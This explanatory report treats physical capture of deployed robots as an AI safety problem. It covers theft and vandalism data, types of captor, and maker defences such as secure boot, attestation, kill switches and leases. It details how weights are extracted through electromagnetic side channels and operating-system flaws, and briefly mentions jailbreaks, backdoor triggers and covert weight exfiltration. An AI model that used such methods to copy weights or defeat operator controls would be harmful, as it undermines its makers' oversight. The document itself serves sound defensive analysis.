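# Physical capture and tampering of deployed robots as an AI safety problem

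## What changes when someone else holds the robot?

In robot security, physical capture means that someone has physical possession of a robot and wants it to do something its maker or operator forbids. This matters for embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act through a physical machine such as a humanoid, delivery robot, drone or self-driving car, because much of the AI may run on a computer inside the machine. Whoever holds the robot (the captor) also holds that computer and everything the maker stored on it. A captor can be a thief, a soldier or the robot's lawful owner.

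Only some robots are embodied AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, uses "robotics" for the whole engineering field, including machines that repeat a fixed program or follow a human driver. It keeps "embodied AI" for agents whose learned intelligence works in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a related term, "physical AI", as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The distinction between robots and embodied AI matters to a captor because an old welding arm holds no learned model worth copying, though its motors are as strong as ever.

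### A delivery robot on the pavement

In 2023 two people in Los Angeles tried to load a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot into a truck. The robot got away, and police used its video to find and arrest the pair, according to The Star's *Food delivery robots are defending themselves with video footage* (2023). A court convicted them. Company emails in 404 Media's *Serve food delivery robots are feeding camera footage to the LAPD* show that the robot's remote driver sent police the video. Even with a camera and a remote driver on the robot's side, the pair could still have driven off with it.

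Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, is a fair guide to what would have been in the back. A current Serve robot travels at up to 11 miles per hour and up to 48 miles on a charge. It has cameras, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Electric motors drive the wheels. The computer sends commands such as "half speed" to motor controllers, circuit boards that turn the commands into electric current for the motors. A mechanical brake stops the robot if its power, electronics or computing fails.

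The onboard computer runs a set of AI models. Some recognise pavements, doorways, traffic signals and pedestrians, while others predict where a moving person or car will go. Each model is stored on the robot as weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has the weights and the surrounding software can run the model. The robot may also store recorded data, such as footage of streets and customers. Serve encrypts the stored data and the robot's communications. Encryption requires keys, which are secret numbers that unlock files or prove to the company's servers that a message comes from a genuine robot. Some of those keys must be on the robot or accessible to it. A modem connects the robot to the operator's cloud for orders, video, location tracking and help from human supervisors.

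Feng and colleagues sort these parts into four layers: the physical layer of sensors and motors, the operating system and the software that passes messages between components, the decision-making algorithms, and the cloud with its updates and fleet data. A captor gets the first three layers at once. The operator still controls the cloud, but the captor may be able to get into it with the robot's keys until the operator cancels them. A robot's keys can also open doors. Serve also runs a hospital robot, Moxi, which delivers medicines and uses badge readers to enter secured areas, so the credential that opens those doors might be the most valuable secret in a stolen Moxi.

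### What the data centre provided

Guards and locked rooms protect an AI model that runs in a data centre, and staff will notice if a server goes missing. Someone who uses the model remotely sees only its answers, and the provider can log the requests and close the account if they look dangerous. A robot in the field carries a copy of the model outside these protections. If a captor cuts the radio link, the company can no longer see what the model does.

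Operators use weaker substitutes. Serve fits its outdoor robots with redundant location trackers and alarms, and remote supervisors can watch the video. These measures help only while the robot has power and a signal, and while somebody is close enough to retrieve it. Passers-by reach the robot before staff do. In the spring of 2026, people in central Philadelphia roughed up a second Uber Eats delivery robot within two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). These incidents don't show how often people open the robots, but people can reach a robot on the pavement without getting past a lock.

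The bigger loss for the defender is the time limit on attacks. An intruder in a server room has to finish before the guards arrive, whereas a captor with a robot in a garage can stop for the night, read up and try again. If each attempt at breaking a protection succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attempt that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 300 tries with a probability of about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, which usually helps the captor too, because people learn from what failed. The captured robot also stops receiving security updates, so it will still have a flaw that researchers publish next year.

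However, the operator can cancel a missing robot's keys to the cloud in minutes if anyone notices that it is missing, and the stolen weights lose value as newer models replace them. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the captor. A robot that erases its secrets when someone opens the case may allow only one try. The captor then needs another robot, which they can buy if that type is on general sale.

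### Weights, limits and the machine itself

Captors want different things, and a robot can be well protected against one aim and wide open to another.

Copying the weights is an attack on secrecy, and it works even if the robot never moves again. The captor needs to read the model successfully only once, because the copy can go anywhere and no one can recall it.

Removing safety limits is an attack on control. A safety limit is anything that keeps a robot from harmful action, from a model's trained refusals to a hard-wired speed limit. On Serve's robots, for example, automatic emergency braking overrides a remote supervisor's command and stops the robot if the command would risk a collision. To remove a limit like that, the captor has to change or bypass what runs on the machine, and might do so without reading the weights.

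Repurposing means putting the robot to a use its maker or operator never agreed to. A captor may not need any secret information to do this. They can give the robot a new task without changing its software, or discard the maker's software and keep the body. Encryption guards against copying but doesn't stop someone from salvaging the motors.

### Four captors

The thief has the weakest position of the four. A thief usually knows little about the machine, has to deal with the tracker first, and probably wants money from selling the robot, its parts, or whatever is in the cargo bin.

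A lawful owner doesn't have to worry about a tracker or a deadline, and can buy two robots of the same model, keep one as a reference and take the other apart. Many owners who do this have good reasons, such as a repair the maker refuses to perform or a camera they want to switch off, and a defence that treats them all as criminals will create problems of its own. Renting blurs the category of owner, because the customer's staff are alone with a machine that belongs to somebody else. In the United States, robots-as-a-service, in which the customer pays for use and the supplier typically keeps ownership, is already the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots, according to a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026).

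Insiders are people who have permission to handle the robot and misuse it. Serve's robots return each night to a depot, where workers charge, maintain and upgrade them. Other employees collect damaged robots, and outside contractors assemble new ones. Any of these people might have an hour with a robot rather than a year, but they may also have the official tools and passwords. Unlike other attackers, insiders leave the robot to go back to work afterwards, so the operator has to notice that anything happened.

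A military adversary who recovers a drone or ground robot from a battlefield can send it to a laboratory with specialists and expensive instruments. The threat of prosecution doesn't deter such an adversary, who may also capture more robots every week. Protection that works well against a thief may therefore do little against a military.

### Hacking from afar and fooling the sensors

Most published work on attacking embodied AI doesn't address physical capture. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and groups attacks by the ability they corrupt: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and the memory and tool use of more independent agents. Its summary table has rows for false sensor signals, hidden triggers planted in a model, and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its safety rules), but no row for someone physically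 taking the robot.

Fooling a robot means feeding it false input without changing its software. Li and colleagues give the example of a small disturbance to a camera's input that makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Once the disturbance ends, the car usually works as well as before. Remote hacking alters or takes over the software through a network, but the owner still has the robot. The owner can disconnect it and the maker can send out a repair, but neither remedy works on a robot that someone else has captured.

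Remote and physical attacks overlap. A remote hacker who gains enough control may be able to download the weights, and a captor who studies one robot may find a flaw that works over the network against the others. Li and colleagues also describe white-box attacks, which require full access to the model, and a copied set of weights provides that access. Feng and colleagues note that safety traditionally concerns random faults and accidents while security concerns deliberate attack, but that in a machine that can hit someone, failures of either kind often cause the same injury.

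### How makers try to keep control

*Secure boot* is a start-up process that checks each piece of software for the maker's signature before running it. A small program fixed permanently in the processor verifies the next program, which verifies the operating system, and so on. If a captor installs an altered operating system, the signature check fails and the robot does not start. However, secure boot does not hide the robot's software or data from the captor, or repair flaws in software that the maker has signed.

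A captor who exploits such a flaw may gain *root access*, which is full control of the computer's operating system. Someone with root access to a delivery robot, for instance, could replace the program that caps its speed, unless another component enforces the cap.

*Encryption at rest* scrambles stored files so that someone who removes a robot's storage drive and connects it to another computer can't read them without the key. This can work well on a laptop because the owner memorizes the password and types it in. A delivery robot has to start in the morning with nobody there to type a password. Its key must therefore be stored inside the machine or arrive over the network, and much of robot security depends on where that key is.

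One defense is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operating system. If a robot decrypted its navigation model only inside this area, then in principle a captor with root access could not read the weights.

*Attestation* lets a device prove to a remote party what software it is running. The operator's server sends the robot a fresh random number. A protected chip computes a mathematical fingerprint of the loaded software, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the result with the approved version. Because the number is new each time, a captor cannot replay a report made before the software was changed. An operator might withhold delivery orders from any robot whose software has changed overnight.

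All of these depend on secret data staying inside a chip. A *side channel* is information that leaks through a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. For example, if a processor takes slightly longer with some keys than others, someone who measures the time can learn something about the key. Some side channels work over a network, but many require the attacker to be close to the chip, and capturing the robot provides that access.

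Designers therefore protect the case around the chip in three ways, none of which is foolproof. *Tamper resistance* makes a device hard to open, for example by setting the circuit board in solid resin. *Tamper evidence*, such as a seal that tears, shows afterwards that a device was opened, which is useful when a robot comes back from a repair shop. *Tamper response* makes the device erase its secrets when someone opens it. A simple form is a switch under the lid that wipes the keys.

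Operators can also act from a distance. A *remote kill switch* lets a maker, operator or authority disable a device, for example by sending a command that locks a stolen robot's wheels. A *lease* is a time-limited permission that the device must renew to keep operating, so a robot with a one-day lease parks itself if it receives no renewal within a day. A captor who blocks the robot's signal can keep the kill command from arriving, but the robot will still stop when its lease expires. Both mechanisms work only if the captor has not yet altered the software or circuits in the robot that they depend on.

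A *class break* is an attack that works on every device of the same design. If a maker gives a thousand robots the same master key, a captor who extracts it from one can use it on all of them, whereas a separate key in each robot would limit the captor to one machine. Shared secrets can therefore make it worthwhile to spend far more on opening a robot than the robot is worth.

### What robots do in late 2026

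IFR (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before. About 117,500 of them moved goods. The next largest group was hospitality robots, which mostly guide visitors or provide telepresence, followed by floor cleaners. Industrial robots are a much larger and older population. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and now run 5 million, many behind fences and factory gates, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number of robots on pavements is small but growing. Serve had roughly 2,050 robots in 44 US cities after the first quarter of 2026, according to Kataria's *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (2026).

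Humanoids are harder to count. The IFR counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, but included only machines taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial and professional work. On a broader count, makers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

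The sources disagree about where these humanoids go. TechNode puts more than 70 per cent in industrial and commercial applications. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* assigns over 60 per cent to entertainment, performance, data production and research, and about 19 per cent to service and guidance. Some of the gap may come from labelling, since a paid stage show is also a commercial use. The difference still matters for capture because a research laboratory, unlike most warehouses, often buys a humanoid to reprogram it.

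How much a captor gains also depends on how much the robot can do alone. The IFR found that most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a human to steer from a distance. Cutting the remote link may therefore leave the captor with a robot that can do little. Serve's sidewalk robots can already drive themselves in certain environments without a supervisor watching each one, which lets one person oversee several deliveries at once. Someone who captured one of these robots would get much of that ability with it.

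## How often are robots stolen or opened up, and by whom?

Delivery-robot companies report that thefts are very rare and that people kick the robots fairly often. There is hardly any public evidence about people opening a robot and getting into its computer, the event that matters most for an AI model.

### What the operators count

In Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026), the heads of three delivery-robot companies said people rarely interfere with their robots. Ahti Heinla of Starship Technologies, which runs more than 2,700 robots in seven countries, said nobody had stolen one in over nine million deliveries. Zach Rash of Coco Robotics also reported no thefts. Ali Kashani of Serve Robotics said 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries had gone unfinished, including those where robots fell over or met infrastructure problems, as well as any where people interfered.

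Kashani gave a looser figure in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), saying that robots were treated roughly on less than 1 per cent of 100,000 trips. The two figures are compatible because a robot can be kicked and still deliver the food.

The start-up Kiwibot fared worse. Its picnic-basket-sized robots had served students in Berkeley since 2017, according to The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* About 1,600 of its first 80,000 campus deliveries, or 2 per cent, involved vandalism. That figure is several years old and comes from a news aggregator's summary, Briefly's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*.

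With no thefts in nine million deliveries, Starship's true theft rate is probably below one in three million. This estimate uses the rule that if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 0.05 when *p* is 3/*n*. But Starship made some of these deliveries on university campuses, which are compact and full of customers who want the robot to arrive. Avride, a rival, is now taking over 21 campuses that Starship used to serve, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). The theft rate on a campus may not apply to a city centre at night.

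All of these companies want cities and investors to believe that pavements are safe for robots, but their theft counts are probably sound because a missing robot is hard to overlook. Their vandalism counts are less reliable. Heinla said that Starship doesn't track interference as a major metric. Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous, and Kashani has written that the company avoids calling them over "every minor incident of robot vandalism", according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. Police records therefore probably miss most vandalism. The police didn't investigate either of two attacks on delivery robots in Philadelphia in the spring of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

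### What people did to the robots

Most of the documented incidents involved a robot's body, its cargo or its journey. The Serve robot in Los Angeles got away before the would-be thieves could do anything with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026) reports that people in Philadelphia have kicked robots, toppled them, run them over, climbed on them and covered them in graffiti. In 2015, someone in the city decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had travelled across Canada, Germany and the Netherlands.

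Some people only want the robot out of the way. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes Carolyn Marvin, 78, who regularly stood in front of delivery robots in Philadelphia. Police arrested her in October 2026 for obstructing a robot, not for tampering with one.

Others want the cargo. A forum post, *Replace the word stop with keep whenever applicable*, copies undated press reports of people robbing delivery robots in California, and of campus robots in North Carolina found on their backs or in a creek. This evidence is weak, but it fits the incentives, because a thief can eat stolen food immediately but would have to find a buyer for a circuit board.

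A thief can use a robotaxi in a crime without stealing the car. *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in June 2026 police were looking for someone who had used a Waymo robotaxi to steal yoga clothes. Waymo did not lose the vehicle or its computer.

Public authorities can also capture robots. German police seized one in Cologne over alleged inappropriate behaviour, according to Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026), and soldiers can recover an enemy's drone.

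A researcher interviewed by the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn ran experiments on why people attack robots. The experiments compared two motives: feeling that the robot deserved it, for instance because it malfunctioned or got in the way, and personal gain, in this case $100. Money was a much stronger motive, which surprised the researcher. A more humanlike appearance did not by itself make people less aggressive. Makers have nonetheless assumed that appearance helps. Kashani told Business Insider that design shapes how people treat the machines, and that drivers pulled over to ask if they could buy an early Serve robot with googly eyes.

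If the experimental results also hold for robots on the street, the low theft rate may be due less to goodwill than to the lack of an obvious market for stolen delivery robots. Thefts could then rise quickly if the robots' parts or models gained resale value.

### A database of flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis seems to suggest that physical access hardly matters. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that 897 of the 1,134 assessed records (79.1 per cent) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, while only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

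The remaining 229 records fall into neither group. They may be flaws that can be exploited only with an ordinary login or similar access to the machine, since the standard severity score for software flaws (CVSS) has a "local" category for these. Someone who captures a robot may well be able to get that access.

The database records each flaw once, whether nobody has ever used it or criminals have used it a thousand times, so it can't show whether captors are rare.

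It also can't show that captors have few flaws to exploit, because the access category is only the minimum access an attacker needs. Someone with the robot in a garage is also within Bluetooth range. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described how anyone that close to a Unitree G1 humanoid could gain root access without a password. Unitree fixed part of the problem in its cloud service in July and released new robot software in September that reportedly blocks the attack. A captor who keeps a G1 offline with the old software may still be able to use the flaw, even though it is classified as wireless.

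The low share of hands-on flaws is also partly due to the mix of products. Only 255 records are specific to robots, and at least some of the rest concern AI software, which has no case to open. But even if all 8 hands-on flaws were in robots, they would still make up only about 3 per cent of the robot records, compared with 0.7 per cent of all records.

Researchers' incentives may explain more. A flaw that gives access to strangers' robots gets more attention than one that works only on a robot the researcher already has. It can also earn money, as Laflamme did with $6,700 in bug bounties, which are rewards that companies offer for reporting flaws. Some bounty programmes may also refuse reports of flaws that require physical access, but at least one relevant policy, VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, explicitly includes robots' hardware components. VicOne is a security company that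 helped to build the database, and one policy doesn't show what robot makers usually accept.

VicOne's part in the project calls for some caution, because the firm sells robot security and benefits when robots look insecure. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the programme vendor-neutral, but the Robotic Hacking Village, the community's event, describes its organisers as the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory. The firm's commercial interest might affect how alarming the analysis sounds, though it gives the firm no obvious reason to favour wireless flaws over physical ones.

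Some weaknesses that help a captor may never enter such a database. If a maker stores a model on an unencrypted drive, the drive works as designed, so there may be no bug to report. The same is true of a service port that the maker left for its own technicians.

The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 robot records, or 49.8 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other flaws may have been fixed without confirmation, but if many are still open, an up-to-date robot may be nearly as easy for a captor to exploit as one that stopped receiving updates last year. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though it has not demonstrated attacks that do so.

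### Buying is easier than stealing

Anyone who wants to open a robot at leisure can often buy one, complete with its manual and charger.

Security researchers routinely work this way. Cesar Cerrudo and a colleague at the security firm IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities, according to the firm's retrospective (IOActive, 2026). The researcher who found a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums tested it on two that he had bought. An attacker could use the digital certificate from one vacuum to send commands over a network to other people's vacuums, until Shark's maker fixed the flaw in its cloud in July 2026. Some flaws that a database lists as remote may therefore depend on someone having had physical possession of a robot.

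The buyer need not be an expert or have bad intentions. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI vacuum communicated, so that he could steer it with a games controller. In the process, he accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums. Azdoufal was already an engineer, but such assistants probably let more owners reverse-engineer a robot at home.

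Someone who wants to tamper with a robot can buy one instead of stealing it. Starship and Coco report that none of their robots has ever been stolen, while makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by TechNode's count. Nearly all of those buyers presumably want a robot for ordinary reasons, but if only one in a thousand wanted to get past the maker's protections, that would be about 19 buyers in six months.

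A robot's price limits how many failed attempts a captor can afford. If each failed attempt ruins the robot and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the captor needs 1/*p* robots on average. A Kiwibot cost about $2,500, so a captor who succeeds one time in ten would expect to spend $25,000, which is a lot for a thief but very little for a rival company or an army. A robot that costs a hundred times as much would deter more of these captors.

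Some robots can't be bought. Waymo runs its robotaxis as a service and Serve operates its own fleet of pavement delivery robots, so someone who wants one has to steal it, find a retired unit or get a job at the depot. Theft and insiders matter most for fleets like these.

### Two surveys of how robots can be attacked

In *Poster*, a short conference study of indoor delivery robots, Alshammari, Luo and Chen assume the attacker knows how the target is built. They note that buying or renting the same model is a realistic way to learn this. In 2023 they collected public manuals, datasheets and videos for 40 models from 14 companies, then marked where an attacker could get in physically or through software.

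The physical entry points include sensors, ports, touchscreens, docking stations and the emergency stop button, which all 40 models have. Makers can't simply remove the stop button, because anyone near the robot must be able to reach it. The study also found lift connections on 37.5 per cent of the models and door connections on 12.5 per cent, so Serve's hospital robot Moxi is probably not the only one whose keys open doors.

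Alshammari and colleagues also examined a copy of the app that runs on one commercial robot and found nothing in it to detect or prevent changes. They altered the app's interface and concluded that an attacker might change delivery details or steal indoor maps and customer information. They did not test a complete robot or report a fix.

The broadest review for humanoids is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025). They screened 530 papers, kept 89, and drew from them 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers, from bottom to top: the motors and frame, sensing, data processing, messaging software, decision-making, applications, and social interaction. Physical tampering belongs mainly to the lower layers. The hardware research they describe includes work on altered firmware (the software built into a component) in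 industrial robot controllers, and on side channels that leak operational data through sound or electromagnetic emissions. Most of this research deals with one device at a time and doesn't examine how a compromised part could affect the rest of the robot.

Surve and colleagues scored three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, using a risk-weighted grid of attacks and defences. The scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent, although people can approach all three robots in much the same way. They call humanoids "perimeter-less" because these robots work outside secured buildings. Yet they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid as of 2025. Their 39 attacks are possibilities drawn from the literature, and an attack that one laboratory tried once counts the same as one that many have repeated.

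### The missing numbers

There seem to be no public figures on how many stolen robots operators recover, how long those robots were missing, or what condition they were in. A robot missing for an afternoon and one missing for six months would each count as one theft, although the second thief had far more time to work on the robot's computer. There also seems to be no count of attempts, successful or not, to extract a model or a key from a robot.

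Incident databases don't show how often robots are stolen or opened up. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page includes a robot that rolled through a crime scene, a low-speed collision with a Waymo and a crash into a Chicago bus shelter. In those cases, robots caused the trouble. If someone quietly opened a robot at home, nobody would have a reason to report it.

Operators could publish how many robots came back with torn seals, how many failed attestation, and how often someone tried to reach the cloud with a missing robot's keys. Each count would miss some captures. For instance, attestation can reveal altered software, but a robot could still pass if its captor copied the weights without changing anything.

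## Can the model's weights be copied from a captured robot?

A captor can copy only the weights stored on the robot. Some robots carry none of their main model, and others carry all of it.

### Where the model runs

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. A VLA needs a lot of computing power, which the maker has to put either in the robot or in a data centre.

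Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, which interprets a scene and plans a robot's next steps, runs in a data centre, and developers reach it over the internet. Someone who steals a robot that depends on it gets the hardware and perhaps a key to the service, but not the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes how attackers clone a model by querying it repeatedly and training their own model on the answers. A captor could in principle do this through the robot's account, but the operator can limit queries or cancel the key, and the result would be an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

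Other robots split the work with a data centre. In the cloud version of Gemini Robotics that Google launched in 2025, a large backbone network in the data centre interprets what the robot sees and chooses an action. A smaller network on the robot, the action decoder, turns that choice into movement. A captor gets the action decoder, which can do little by itself. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* describes the same two parts in a later version that runs entirely on the robot, and puts the full cycle from perception to action at 250 milliseconds. A slow connection could easily double that time, which is one reason to run the whole model on the robot.

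The current onboard version is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which came out in July. It works without a network, so a robot that uses it has to carry the whole model. So far Google has given it only to trusted testers. This limits the number of robots a captor could take it from, but doesn't protect the model on any of those robots.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, also runs its model, Helix, entirely on the robot, using low-power graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot spends four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher using only its onboard sensors, with no human intervention. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code with a neural network that handles balance and walking. A captor who copied all of Helix 02's weights would therefore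 get much of the robot's physical skill as well as its ability to follow instructions.

Keeping the model in the cloud protects the weights best, but then the robot can't do much when the connection drops. An onboard model has to be small enough for the robot's computer, but a captor who copies it may still get a model nearly as good as the maker's best. In 2025, McKay reported in *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* that the first on-device version of Gemini Robotics scored nearly as high as the cloud version.

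### Six gigabytes

A model's size is roughly its number of weights times the number of bytes per weight. A robot model with 3 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes. If the maker rounds the weights to one byte each, as is common on small computers, it takes up 3 gigabytes. Either version fits on a cheap memory stick, and the larger one takes a minute to copy at 100 megabytes per second.

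The size of the weights is more of an obstacle for someone who breaks into a data centre from outside than for someone who has captured a robot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who already has access to the unencrypted weights on a server but has to send them out over the network, hidden in the model's answers to fake accounts. A captor can plug in a USB drive instead, with nobody monitoring the transfer.

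A robot model's size therefore doesn't protect it, but encryption can. However, the robot has to decrypt the weights to use them. Unless they stay inside a trusted execution environment, someone with root access to the running robot may be able to read them from memory. An attacker might also infer the weights from the chip's physical emissions, without attacking the software.

### Weights from electromagnetic leakage

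The best-known demonstration on the kind of hardware robots use is *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025). It studies the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers for devices such as cameras, drones and robots. The attack uses statistics to infer the weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing.

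Their main target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about 5.3 million weights. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect features. On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, or about 0.2 per cent of the network. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 from the first layer. They also recovered weights from a separate network with a single layer of a different type. The team had filled EfficientNet with random weights, so they were testing the method, not stealing a working model.

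The attacker must open the device and measure it while it processes many known inputs, and in some cases must also choose those inputs. They must know the network's structure in advance, and the team also used a second, identical device to learn how the chip leaks information. Someone who has bought two of the robots could meet most of these conditions, but a thief with one robot and no laboratory probably couldn't.

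Extraction is also slow. On the Jetson Nano, measurement took ten days and preparing the data took another day or two, after which each weight took about six minutes. At that rate, EfficientNet-B0 would take one computer 60 years. The work divides well among many computers, so a thousand might finish in about three weeks if the deeper layers were no harder than the first two. This is consistent with what Horvath and colleagues concluded, that a full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. At the same rate, a robot model with 3 billion weights would take 34,000 years on one computer and 34 years on a thousand. Deeper layers can also be harder. On the Orin Nano, the attacker would have to guess four weights at a time from the second layer onwards, and the team didn't get past the first layer.

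Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. That is reasonable advice for a computer in a locked cabinet, but the maker of a pavement robot can't follow it. (Chip and software designers can also reduce the leakage itself, usually at some cost in speed.)

BarraCUDA did not test transformers, the type of network behind language models and most VLAs. Several of the same researchers tested them in a follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They first recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small convolutional network on an Orin Nano, with far fewer measurements than BarraCUDA needed. The network ran on the specialised GPU circuits that large models rely on, which BarraCUDA had not attacked.

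They then tested Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, running on a desktop graphics card. From a metre away, through glass, they could detect emissions that depended on the weights. To see whether these emissions were enough to recover a weight, they assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a row, then tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 candidate values. They did this in three parts of the model, and the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

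This shows that transformers leak information about their weights, but not that an attacker can copy a whole model this way. *Kraken* (Horvath and colleagues) describes the practical use of the long-distance attack as limited and full extraction as a challenging problem. Attacks that depend on choosing the network's inputs also don't carry over to language models, because these models first convert each word into a fixed set of numbers that the attacker can't freely choose. The attack's range matters less to a captor, who can get as close to the chip as they like.

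A captor might need far fewer weights if the developer adapted an open model with LoRA, as many companies do. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the additions are secret. For a square block of *d* × *d* weights, LoRA stores 2*dr* numbers, where *r* is a small number that the developer chooses. If *d* is 2,048 and *r* is 16, that is 65,536 numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the block's roughly 4.2 million weights. *Kraken* gives this as a reason why model size alone may not protect a company. Even so, 65,536 is nearly seven times the number of weights that BarraCUDA recovered, and a large model has many such blocks.

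Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to leakage in finished products. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, notes that many studies of FPGAs, another type of chip that can be reprogrammed, use simplified designs that omit details strongly affecting leakage. BarraCUDA and Kraken did use commercial hardware and Nvidia's own software, but neither team attacked a robot.

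### The structure without the weights

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered a neural network's structure, but none of its weights, from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for cameras and other devices. The structure consists of the network's layers, their types and sizes, and settings such as how far a filter moves at each step.

Across 18 image-processing networks with between 28 and 242 layers, they got 99.91 per cent of the structure right on average. The errors were small, such as counting 963 units in a layer that had 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the shortest network would take three and a half days and the longest about a month.

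The attacker must have physical access to the chip while it is running, know which software framework it uses, and be able to run other models on the same device, but doesn't need root access. In networks where a layer combines the outputs of several earlier layers, the attacker still can't always tell which ones. Kurian and colleagues assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly, and found that a wrong guess did not prevent later layers from being read correctly. They reported the weakness to Google and suggested countermeasures, such as adding dummy operations, but don't report a fix.

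A rival who has only a network's structure still lacks its weights, and would have to find the data and pay for the training. Makers often publish the structure or use one that is already public. Knowing the structure meets one of BarraCUDA's requirements, but the two teams worked on different chips, and neither produced a working copy of a complete model.

*Leaking at the Edge*, a later study of the same Google chip by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, recovers the model's inputs instead of the model itself. That is a serious privacy problem if the device handles medical images. It matters less after a robot has been captured, because the robot then mostly sees the place where its captor keeps it.

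### Flaws in the robot's computer

A captor who can get control of the computer doesn't need all this effort, because they may be able to copy every weight at once. On 31 March 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in Jetson Linux, the operating system for its Jetson computers, that could give a captor this control. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor series as affected. An attacker needs physical access but no account or password, and could run their own code, gain higher privileges, and read or change data.

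CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), the Croatian national response team's copy of the record, gives the flaw a severity of 7.6 out of 10. The US analysts judged that the damage would stay within the component that has the flaw, which gives a score of 6.8 under the standard formula. Both scores are lower than they would be if the flaw could be exploited over a network, because the scoring system counts the need for physical access as a difficulty, though a captor already has that access.

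Nvidia fixed the flaw in versions 35.6.4 and 36.5 of Jetson Linux. The record lists only version 38.2 of the newest line as affected. Robot makers still have to get the fix from Nvidia and deliver it to each robot.

Nvidia disclosed two related flaws on the same day. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) describes one, with a severity of 5.2, that could disclose information. Exploiting it also requires physical access, along with low privileges on the machine. The other flaw affects the Xavier and Orin series and can be exploited over a network. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026), it could expose encrypted data across devices that share a machine ID, which would make it a class break for those devices. The same two versions, 35.6.4 and 36.5, fix it.

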